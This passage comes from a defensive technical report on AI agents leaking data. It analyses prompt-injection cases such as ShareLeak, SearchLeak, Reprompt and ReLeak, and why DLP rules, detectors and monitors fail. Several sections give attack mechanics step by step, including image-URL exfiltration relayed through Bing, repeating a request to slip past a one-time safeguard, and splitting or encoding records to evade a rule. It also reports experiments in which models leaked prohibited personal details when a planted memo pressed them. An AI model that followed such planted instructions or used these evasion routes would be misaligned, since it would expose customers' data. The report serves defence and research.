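|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector rule, SharePoint and Outlook in the same group | Sent | Sent | Sent | Content and recipient |
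| Connector rule, SharePoint and Outlook in different groups | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Whether the email is legitimate |
| Pattern for social security numbers | Sent | Sent | Sent | Data in any other format |
| Fingerprint of a blank company form | Sent | Sent | Sent | Text that isn't on the form |
| Classifier trained on customer records | Possibly stopped | Probably sent | Probably stopped | Unfamiliar or reworded text |
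| "Confidential" label | Sent if unlabelled | Sent if unlabelled | Sent if unlabelled | Copies that lose the label |
| Any outside recipient | Stopped | Sent | Stopped | Whether the recipient is entitled to the data |
| Ten or more customers' telephone numbers and an outside recipient | Sent | Sent | Stopped | Small batches and encoded numbers |

Only the combined rule in the last row gives the right result for all three emails. It uses ordinary features of Purview: a match against the company's own records, a minimum count, a condition for outside recipients and a blocking action. The leak in the running example therefore came from a gap in the company's rules, which the company could have closed without giving up the agent. A similar rule might have caught the data in ShareLeak, which also included telephone numbers.

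An attacker who knows how the combined rule works can still evade it easily. The planted text could tell the agent to leave out the telephone numbers, encode them, or send the records in 23 emails of no more than nine records each. The rule would also allow one customer's record to go to the wrong outsider, because it counts records without checking whose they are. Lowering the limit would catch smaller leaks, but it would also block replies to business customers with several contacts on file.

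### The Copilot bug CW1226324

In early 2026, a code error kept Microsoft's software from applying a DLP rule that covered the right data. Organisations could use a DLP policy to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which answers questions using a user's work files and email, from processing emails labelled confidential. Copilot Chat summarised these emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and notes that inboxes were unaffected, although sent messages often include earlier replies from other people.

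Microsoft tracked the bug as CW1226324 and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test after the fix arrived, in which Copilot found a labelled email about a fictitious project but refused to disclose its contents. Fox News reported that Microsoft did not say how many organisations the bug affected.

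In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the statement in The Stack says the user had written the emails. But customers had set up the rule to keep Copilot from processing those emails, whoever was asking, and the rule failed. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon Web Services, told The Stack that many executives think applying a label satisfies their duty of care, when their security also depends on the provider's latest code.

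The bug involved no planted instructions, and the accounts do not describe any data reaching an outsider. It also needed a different fix from the 200-record email, because Copilot customers already had a suitable rule and had to wait for Microsoft to fix the software. They could still test the rule themselves from time to time with a harmless labelled email in each folder, including Sent Items and Drafts.

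## Why a flagged request can still run

A request can still run even when the detector works perfectly, because the detector only flags the request and other software has to block it. In the ShareLeak demonstration, one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms reportedly flagged the attack, but the agent still emailed the customer data.

### How a correct warning gets lost

Suppose the company with the sales agent installs a detector for planted instructions, and the detector correctly flags the 200-record email. The email could still go out for any of these reasons:

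| Problem | What happens to the email | What the company has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The check runs after the action | The mail service delivers it before the detector reaches a verdict | Run the check first |
| The rule only logs or warns | It goes out, and the log gains an entry | Set the rule to block |
| The detector reports to something that can't stop the tool | It goes out, and an analyst sees an alert | Connect the detector to the software that runs tool calls |
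| The check covers only the first request | The detector stops one attempt, and the agent tries again | Check every attempt |
| The check times out | The agent gets no answer and sends it | Speed up the check, or block when there is no answer |

A product's detection rate therefore covers only part of what a buyer needs to know. The chance of stopping an attack is

P(stopped) = P(checked) × P(flagged | checked) × P(blocked in time | flagged)

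The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented example, the detector examines 80% of malicious actions and flags 95% of those, and half of the flags lead to a block before the action runs. The company stops 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 38% of attacks. Flagging every examined malicious action would raise this only to 40%.

### Copilot Studio's runtime checks

Copilot Studio has built-in protection against prompt injection from users and from outside material. Microsoft calls the second kind a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Microsoft says agents block both kinds at run time and that all published agents have threat detection turned on automatically.

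These protections can miss attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers ReLeak, a set of flaws that Cato AI Labs published on 3 December 2026. Microsoft's XPIA protections failed to stop the researchers' attacks. ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a finished assistant, so it doesn't directly test Copilot Studio.

Microsoft's audit log for Copilot has a true-or-false field for whether the software detected an XPIA in a file, email or other item that Copilot accessed. Other fields record whether the access succeeded and whether a policy restricted it. An investigator who finds "true" in the first field still has to check whether anything stopped the action.

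An organisation can add an external check that examines each tool call before it runs. The check can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the organisation's own software. Microsoft announced this option in September 2025 and gave the example of an external system blocking an email that would share too much information.

Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends the checker:

- the user's latest message and the recent chat history
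- the results of tools that the agent has already used
- the tool that the agent wants to use, the model's reason for choosing it and the proposed inputs
- identifiers for the agent, the user and the organisation, and for the event that triggered the agent, if there was one

For the 200-record email, the checker would receive the outsider's address, the full message and the results of the earlier customer-list search, none of which a connector rule uses. A sample exchange in Microsoft's developer guide shows how these details can help. A user asks the agent to email a customer, and the checker blocks the proposed message because it has the right address in the "to" field but an outsider's in the blind-copy field.

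However, a checker may not use everything it receives. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* explains that the company's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs. The product could look for 200 customers' details in the body of an email, but it wouldn't use the chat history or earlier results to work out why the agent was sending them.

The checker can allow or block a tool call but can't edit it. If an administrator selects a CrowdStrike rule that would normally alter the data, such as by masking it, the rule only reports the match and lets the call through. The administrator may believe the agent's emails are being cleaned when the software is only recording what they contain. CrowdStrike also offers a setting with no policy, which only logs activity.

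The external check also covers only agents that use "generative orchestration", in which the model chooses its tools as it goes. It doesn't cover what Microsoft calls classic agents, which follow steps a person laid out in advance.

Microsoft's Defender researchers describe how the check could stop an attack much like the one on the sales agent. In their example, a finance agent processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox, and an outsider emails it instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and send back the results. Defender blocks the search before it starts, so the agent never retrieves the information. This illustration from the product's maker shows where the check can block an action, but not how often its decisions are correct.

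Defender can also block a suspicious action without showing an alert in its portal, the reverse of what happened with ShareLeak. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, this happens if an administrator hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender. An empty alert page is therefore poor evidence that nobody has attacked an agent. Logs of the agent's outbound tool calls, which Directions on Microsoft (2025) lists among the features Defender adds, may be better evidence.

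### When the check gives no answer

The external checker has one second to reply. Under the original rule, the agent treated a missing reply as approval and carried on, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) also reported. Engineers say that such a check "fails open", whereas one that "fails closed" stops the action if no reply arrives.

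Administrators can now choose what happens when the checker returns an error or doesn't respond in time. The default still allows the agent to continue, but Microsoft's setup instructions say an administrator can select "Block the query" under "Set error behavior". CrowdStrike describes the same two choices. The option existed by May 2026, when the description of the settings in *Control 1.8*, a guide for financial firms, was last checked.

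Microsoft hasn't updated all of its documentation to match. A note on the same setup page still says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, and the developer guide says that a late reply counts as "allow". Both statements probably date from the original rule, and both are still true of the default. A company that selects "Block the query" can check that the setting works by connecting a test agent to a checker set to reply late.

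How much the default matters depends on why the checker fails to respond. Suppose 10 of a million tool calls are malicious, and the checker misses its deadline on 0.1% of all calls. If the default is to allow those calls, about 1,000 would run unchecked. But if the delays were random, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 was malicious.

Delays may not be random, though. During an outage the checker misses every call, and some checkers may take longer to check long emails. The check on an email with 200 records would then be more likely to time out than the check on a reply to one customer.

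If the agent fails closed, an outage at the security supplier would stop it from using any tools. *Control 1.8* recommends allowing actions on error for personal productivity agents, where availability matters more, and blocking them for agents that a team or the whole firm uses. By that standard, the sales agent should fail closed, because it has access to every customer's record and a delayed reply to an enquiry does little harm.

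### What could explain the flag in ShareLeak

Several of these paths fit the reports of ShareLeak:

- The built-in protection may have recorded the attack without blocking it. This needs no optional product, but it conflicts with Microsoft's statement that the protection blocks such attacks.
- A detector may have reached its verdict after the agent had sent the email.
- An external checker may have missed the deadline. A timeout alone wouldn't produce a flag, but a checker that took 1.2 seconds could record a "block" verdict in its own log after Copilot Studio had let the email go.
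- A detector may have covered only part of the attack. It could have flagged the form text or the search of the customer lists, for example, without having any control over the email.

The external check was available only as a preview when Capsule found the flaw in November 2025. Microsoft planned its general release for 10 December, five days after confirming the flaw, according to a Microsoft notice on itelio's website. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports that Capsule had connected an external checker. The built-in protection is therefore the simplest candidate, but this is a guess that the public record neither confirms nor rules out.

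The times of the flag and the email would help identify what failed. If the flag came first, the fault lay in how the system responded to it. A stricter response could not have stopped an email that had already been sent.

### SearchLeak and a safeguard that ran too late

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) documents a timing failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis, which sells data-security products, found that an outsider could steal information from an employee who clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious links would not have blocked it.

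The attack worked as follows:

1. The link contained text that Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot searched the employee's email and placed what it found inside the web address of an image in its answer.
2. Copilot displayed the answer while it was still writing it. The employee's browser came across the image and immediately sent a request for it.
3. Copilot finished the answer, and Microsoft's safeguard converted it into harmless text that a browser would not act on. By then the request had already left.

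The browser also had a list of sites it could load images from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was. The browser sent its request to Bing's image search, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text. The browser's list didn't apply to requests from Bing's servers.

The safeguard treated every finished answer the same way, so it didn't have to recognise an attack. A better detector running at the same point would not have helped. Copilot Studio's external check probably wouldn't have helped either, even if it had covered this product, because the request came from the employee's browser and was not a tool call. Varonis recommends making the output safe as the browser displays it.

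In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. That can be serious because some services put login codes in subject lines. Varonis says the method could reach anything the employee could open through Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw, rated it critical and assigned it CVE-2026-42824. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the work as a research demonstration and notes no reports of active exploitation.

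Data can also leave long after the answer is complete. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Copilot saved a document with a link that contained confidential data, and Microsoft's background services later opened the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that this could happen even after the chat had ended. Microsoft patched that flaw in November 2026, and no thefts are known. A company that checks only what happens during a conversation would miss such a transfer.

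### Reprompt and a safeguard that covered one request

The safeguard in Varonis' *Reprompt* ran at the right time but covered too little. The flaw affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, and the attack also began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. The planted instructions told Copilot to fetch a web address containing the user's information, which would have sent it to whoever ran the site.

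Copilot had a safeguard against this, which could remove sensitive data from an address before fetching it, but it applied only to the first request. The researchers tested it with a made-up secret phrase and told Copilot to carry out each action twice. Copilot removed the phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second.

Varonis suggests that Microsoft limited the safeguard for performance reasons, but gives no evidence. A company that tested the safeguard once would have seen it work. A useful test has to repeat the action, because an agent may retry after a failure without being told to.

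The researchers then had their server answer each request with a new instruction. They could request the user's location in one reply and a summary of a recent conversation in the next. Someone who inspected only the original link could not have known what data the attacker would take. The exchange could continue after the user closed the chat.

Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*. Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, although SearchLeak later used the same kind of link against them.

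Approval steps can have similar gaps. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, discusses an assistant that could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could include images hosted elsewhere, so opening one could send data to an outsider even though the message itself stayed in the user's inbox.

### Why operators avoid blocking

Some flagged requests still run because an administrator chose not to block them. Administrators do this mainly because most tool calls are harmless, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

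Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they lead to the following result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The probability that a flagged call is malicious is

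9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.00095

About one alarm in 1,050 is real. If the company blocks every flagged call, it stops nearly all the attacks but also about 10,000 legitimate actions. In Copilot Studio, a block stops the agent's work on that request, so a false alarm can stop more than one email. If a typical task takes 10 tool calls and false alarms are independent, nearly 10% of legitimate tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

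If the company only logs the flags, somebody has to review them. Reviewing 10,000 flags at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours, and by then any stolen data has gone.

Blocking may still be worthwhile despite this calculation, because a leak usually costs much more than a delayed email. If each wrongly blocked action costs the company $5, blocking saves money once the average attack would cost more than about $5,300, which a leak of 200 customer records could easily exceed. But staff would deal with false alarms every day and most would never see an attack, so a security team can expect steady pressure to relax the rule.

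The Cloud Security Alliance's October 2026 survey found signs of this pressure, with false positives and objections from the business limiting how far organisations enforce DLP. According to the report, as quoted by IT Brew, companies mostly use DLP for "detection and post-event forensics". Jazz, the competing vendor that sponsored the survey, also had an interest in this finding.

In the Alliance's wording, the survey's 16% figure covers only the most significant incident of each respondent who had suffered data loss. IT Brew describes it as the share of "reported detections" that DLP blocked before data left, which sounds like a success rate for all the alarms DLP raised.

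This way of counting probably makes DLP look worse than it is, because a company whose DLP stopped every serious attempt might well report no data loss and so drop out of the calculation. The figure is decent evidence that DLP often fails to prevent the incidents companies remember most, but it doesn't measure the share of all attempted leaks that DLP stops.

Many security products let customers begin with logging for this reason. CrowdStrike advises its customers to start with monitoring and reporting, then turn on blocking for the risks they identify. This is sensible if a company uses the time to measure the detector's false alarms. But if nobody ever turns on blocking, the detector would record the theft of the company's customer list without stopping it.

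A company can also make blocking more practical by reducing false alarms. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alarms from 10,000 to about 100, and roughly one alarm in 12 would be real. Raising the detection rate to 100% instead would catch only half an attack more on average.

If the company can't get a better detector, it can block fewer kinds of action. Suppose only 10,000 of the million tool calls send customer data outside the company, and all 10 attacks are among them. The original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 100 of those calls. The company could block flagged calls in that group and only log flagged calls outside it. The sales agent's flagged emails to outside addresses would then be blocked, but it could still search the customer list and write to colleagues.

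## Why permission to act is not permission to disclose

A permission check usually leaves out the facts the company needs to stop the sales agent's 200-record email while still letting the customer reply through.

### The two tests

In its simplest form, authorisation depends on three things:

A(i, a, r) ∈ {allow, deny}

Here i is the identity, a is the action and r is the resource. All three are the same for each of the sales agent's emails, so the answer never changes. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on more:

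D(i, a, r, d, s, q, p) ∈ {allow, deny}

The second test adds the data d, its source s, the recipient q and the purpose p. The customer reply passes this test, but the 200-record email fails it.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar test for tool calls, covering the source, the data, the purpose, the destination and the field of the tool call that would hold the data. A company might let an agent use a customer's occupation to route a support request, for example, but not send it to a marketing service.

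An organisation could put all seven terms into an attribute-based policy, but ordinary grants are much less detailed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content.

Purpose is the hardest term to supply. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if someone chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. By this definition, two identical emails can have different purposes if they were sent as part of different plans.

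### Why identical inputs get identical decisions

Let x be a proposed transfer and φ(x) everything that a control reads about it, including anything the control remembers from earlier transfers. The control's decision is then C(φ(x)), where C is its rule. Suppose a legitimate transfer L and a leak K look the same to the control:

φ(L) = φ(K), so C(φ(L)) = C(φ(K))

The control must therefore allow both or block both, and it makes one mistake either way.

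Replacing the rule with a language model doesn't avoid this. If the model blocks this input with probability b, it wrongly blocks L with probability b and wrongly allows K with probability 1 − b. The two error rates add up to 1, so a stricter model allows K less often only by blocking L more often.

The proof concerns a particular pair of transfers and a particular set of features. It does not show that DLP must fail, because a control that reads more may be able to tell the two apart:

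| What the control reads | Customer reply and 200-record email | The same record sent to an accountant, at an employee's request or a stranger's |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, action and resource | Identical | Identical |
| Also the data and the recipient | Different | Identical |
| Also where the request came from | Different | Different |

In the last column, an employee asks the agent to send one customer's record to the customer's accountant. In the other version, the accountant plants the request in the web form without the customer's knowledge. The two emails could be identical, so even a perfect content rule would treat them alike.

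*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tracking an agent's total disclosures can help. In its experiment, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, acted as a calendar agent that was allowed to disclose only a limited amount in total. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted on its own. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made little difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of the agent's disclosures allowed no violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

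But the extra feature has to differ between legitimate and harmful actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that checks whether outside text influenced an agent's actions. When the outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones. In a separate test of 200 inputs, turning on the defence cut attack success from 16% to zero, but it also cut the agent's score for useful work from 60% to 28%.

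### Leaks that no single run reveals

Some violations of purpose appear only when separate runs are compared. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each message is harmless by itself, but together they show that the hidden reason affected the answer. Someone who knew the pattern could therefore learn about the interview.

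Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. This follows closely from their definition, under which a single run always complies. A monitor could still block every message the assistant writes after reading the confidential details, but many of those messages would be legitimate.

Nine language models also judged the scheduling example step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked it, and the ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked at least one step in 3 of 30 trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials. The results table doesn't include how often the models flagged harmless pairs, so the perfect scores may partly reflect a tendency to flag any difference between runs.

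The 200-record email is an easier case, since its contents and recipient are enough to condemn it.

### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to files there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

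The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use its own authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but when it called the operating system to open a file, it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

Checking file names was a poor remedy because someone might have a legitimate reason to write to the compiler's directory, and the compiler would need an update whenever Tymshare added another sensitive file. The company tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

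Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The sales agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The stranger who fills in the form can't read the customer list, but the agent can. The mail service receives the same token whether the agent is acting on the company's instructions or the stranger's. Hardy's compiler, however, destroyed data and disclosed none. Capabilities could stop a stranger from choosing which records the agent opens. They would help less with an agent that needs the whole list for its work and is also allowed to write to strangers, because it can copy from the list into a message.

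Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a signed-in user who gets an agent to access something the user can't, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. They classify planted text separately. David C's broader usage is closer to Hardy's point, since in both cases someone without authority uses the program's authority.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program that needs the data to do its job. A customer runs a service that someone else wrote and gives it confidential input. Even if the customer has prevented all unauthorised access, the service can pass the input to the service's owner, generally without any sign that it has done so. Lampson calls preventing this the confinement problem.

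He sorts the possible routes into three groups:

- storage that another program can read, such as a temporary file
- legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, which could encode some of the data
- covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as changes in how heavily the service loads the computer

The sales agent's email belongs in the second group. Lampson thought that restricting the form of a bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but one email can hold all 200 records. If the scheduling assistant chooses one of eight free slots, its choice can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits.

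Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. He rejects this as impractical, and it would leave an agent without tools. His alternative, masking, lets the caller determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the sales agent, full masking would require the company to fix the recipient and wording of each reply in advance, which would prevent the leak but leave little for a language model to do. A partial version would fix only the recipient, using the address on file for that customer.

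Two of his other conditions are also hard for agents to meet. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, but many agents keep notes about earlier tasks. Any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts that program, and an agent may call dozens of outside services.

In Lampson's account, the hostile party is the owner of the service. An agent's developer and operator may both be honest while the hostile instructions come from a document the agent reads.

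### What changes when the deputy is an AI agent

In Hardy's story, the user supplied the file name through an input meant for file names. A planted instruction reaches an agent mixed with text that the agent is supposed to read. Surapani and colleagues add that the authority behind an agent's action may be spread across a user, an operator, several agents and the services they call. They trace one path through such a system:

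1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent opens a message from an outsider.
3. Text in the message asks for something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task was read-only.
5. A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
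6. The service at the end confirms who is calling. It can't tell that a stranger's text prompted the call or that the user authorised only a summary.

This illustration is not experimental evidence, but it shows that by step 6 the request no longer carries the facts needed to refuse it. Passing on the read-only restriction at step 4 would stop this attack. It would help less if the user had asked the agent to summarise the invoices and email the summary to a supplier, because that task requires permission to send.

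An agent's choice is also probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would overwrite the billing file every time it received that file name, so an engineer could reproduce the fault, fix it and confirm the fix. A language model may ignore a planted instruction many times and then follow it, which makes a clean test result harder to interpret. If an agent resists n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

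1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a planted request to forward data in all 10 of Pandey and colleagues' trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. It also leaked no data in 80 trials of the scheduling problem, which lowers the upper limit to 3.7%. Both limits apply only to the prompts the researchers tried, and an attacker can write new ones.

### Permission to use a tool, with any inputs

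Many developers build agents with software frameworks that pass the model's tool calls to the tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, using "capability" in a looser sense than Hardy's. By default, none of them checks whether the particular values in a call are authorised and refuses the call if they aren't.

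The frameworks may check that an input has the right form, but that check can't distinguish an attacker's account number from a genuine one, or an outsider's email address from a customer's.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated payment system. The test used a fixed tool call, standing in for a misled model's output, that would redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code executed the call. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the identical call because the account wasn't on a list that the operator had approved and the model couldn't change.

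ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. In a further 40 attempts, another model saw the reasons for each refusal and tried again. That model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These tests were small, and the tool's author ran them. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison with the limit failed to catch.

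The audit covers default settings, and developers can add their own checks or require human approval. The payout example also suits this kind of control unusually well, because a merchant has few legitimate payout accounts and can list them. But the sales agent may legitimately reply to anyone who might fill in the form. A list of approved addresses would block replies to new customers, and it wouldn't stop the agent from sending one approved customer another customer's record.

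The paper also summarises a related benchmark of 27 models, in which planted text presented a harmful action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. A company that picks a cheaper model to save money on high-volume work, such as answering web enquiries, may therefore need stricter checks on the model's tool calls.

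### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can work under its own account or with rights delegated by the person it is helping. Microsoft supports both, including agents with their own mailboxes. An agent with delegated rights can reach only what the user is allowed to access and has consented to let it access.

Copilot Studio also lets the person who builds an agent connect a tool with their own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent then reaches that tool with the builder's access. Microsoft warns that this can let users retrieve information that only the builder should see. Administrators can turn this option off, but it is on by default.

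Other vendors divide things similarly. Salesforce says its employee agents work as the logged-in person. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a default in which the agent takes on the roles of the user who invokes it, with a separate account for agents that need more. In Workday's delegated mode, the agent can do only what both the user's permissions and its own list of skills allow:

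P<sub>effective</sub> = P<sub>user</sub> ∩ P<sub>agent</sub>

Delegation addresses the salary example well. If an employee can't open the salary file, an agent working with that employee's rights can't either, but an agent with its own account and broad access could. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026), from a company that sells security for such systems, describes this as the sharpest risk in Agentforce.

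However, delegation does not protect data that the user is allowed to read. Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one message contains planted instructions to email the customer list to an attacker. The manager is allowed to read the list and email people outside the company, so the assistant can do both on her behalf. Every permission check passes, and the list goes to the attacker under her name. Varonis' SearchLeak attack similarly reached whatever the employee could open. Workday's intersection would help only if the assistant's skills excluded reading the list or sending email.

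Delegation also requires a user whose rights the agent can borrow, and the person who fills in the sales agent's public form has no company account. Microsoft warns that if an administrator turns off builders' credentials in Copilot Studio, agents that run in the background or start automatically will fail because nobody is there to sign in. An agent like the one in ShareLeak therefore needs some standing access, and the company has to decide how much.

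Salesforce gives similar advice about outside agents that connect through a user's account. Since the company may not know who built the agent or how it behaves, Salesforce recommends giving the agent its own permissions instead of reusing the user's. This puts less data at risk, but the agent could still misuse any data it needs for its task.

### When the data is already in the conversation

An agent can leak something it has already read without opening a file. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong and colleagues gave models a profile containing a fictional person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The models had to draft the inputs for a tool call about a product offer, and the researchers' policy prohibited using any of the four details. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the details were required for a purpose such as an audit or a product launch.

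The team tested five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, each under six levels of pressure and four versions of the privacy instructions, for a total of 120 sessions. In 60 sessions, the tool call included at least one of the four prohibited details. Those sessions leaked an average of 3.25 details.

| Privacy instructions given to the model | Sessions that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
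| Do not send the four details unless authorised | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose or destination, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

The overall leak rate of 50% includes sessions that gave the model no privacy instruction, so the fairer figure is 40 leaks in the 90 sessions that included one. Stricter wording helped, but unevenly. Under the strictest version, the two DeepSeek models leaked in none of their 12 sessions, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18.

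We can't tell from the experiment how much the memo contributed. Twenty sessions had no memo, only empty fields for the personal details, and the paper doesn't report leaks separately for each level of pressure. Some models may have filled in the fields because they were there. For a company, that would still be a disclosure problem, but not evidence of a successful attack.

The comparison between models is also rough, because each model had only six sessions per version of the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears safest, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its responses contained inputs that the software could check. The leak rate among those 14 was 36%.

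Dong and colleagues captured the proposed tool calls on their own computer and sent nothing to an outside service. Their results show how readily a model will prepare a prohibited disclosure, which a control between the model and the tool could still stop. They replayed 12 sessions through such a control, configured with the permitted purpose, destination and fields for each value. It blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a mixed test, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorised ones. This confirms that the rule works when someone has correctly supplied all the terms of the disclosure test. Labels that follow data are meant to make supplying those terms easier.

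### The human insider and the ordinary-looking log

Security teams call this problem insider risk when it involves a person. An employee who takes the customer list to a competitor may use a valid password, an approved computer and a file they need for their job.

*Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, an advisory by DTEX, which sells products for monitoring insiders, describes two simulations with Anthropic's desktop agent. In the first, a user sent instructions from a phone, and the agent took 24 minutes to summarise Salesforce data and paste the result into a draft Outlook email. DTEX did not send the email. In the second, the agent archived files and transferred them through the Cowork app in 10 minutes. The person giving the instructions played the insider, so neither test involved planted text. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* notes that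 DTEX's work didn't exploit a software bug.

A misled agent is more like an employee who falls for a fraudulent email than one who steals. It has no grudge and no plan to join a competitor, so warning signs such as a recent resignation don't apply. The threat of dismissal doesn't apply either. An employee might wonder why a stranger wants 200 customer records and ask a colleague. An agent may question the request too, but the company can't count on it.

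The proof about identical inputs applies to investigators as well as controls. If an audit log contains only the identity, action, resource and time, the entries for the customer reply and the 200-record email will both show that the agent's account sent a message successfully. An investigator can't tell from those fields which message leaked the data.

Delegation can make activity records harder to interpret. Glean, which sells workplace AI agents, tells customers that when an agent uses a person's identity, its actions appear in audit logs as that person's. DTEX had difficulty distinguishing human actions from an agent's, although the chain of programs running on the computer often revealed the agent. DTEX's software couldn't read the instructions sent from the phone. CyberScoop reports that without logs of prompts, a company may be unable to tell whether an agent malfunctioned or followed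 malicious instructions.

Unusual behaviour can help reveal data theft even when the credentials are valid. In August 2025, attackers used valid OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, to take data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance lists unexpected locations and unusually high numbers of requests among the signs that can expose intruders with legitimate tokens. A misled agent would give fewer clues than a token thief. The sales agent would connect from its usual server with its own token, and the 200-record email might be one of hundreds of messages that day. The company might still notice the size of the message or the search of the customer list if it logged them.

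A more complete record could settle the matter, because, as Dong and colleagues note, an auditor who has the prompt, the authorisation rules and the full inputs to the tool can see a copied value directly. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence. In their experiment, the two DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions and never described what they were doing as an exception to the rules. To audit the sales agent, the company would need to keep the form text, the customer search results and the complete outgoing email. Those logs would contain customer records, so the company would have to restrict which people and agents could read them.

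## How data leaves after one route is closed

An agent that can send email can usually send data in other ways too. It may be able to display an image, write to a shared record, answer in a chat window or hand the job to another agent, all of which are normal features. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated leaks through each of them in products from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, and several of the fixes closed one route but left another open.

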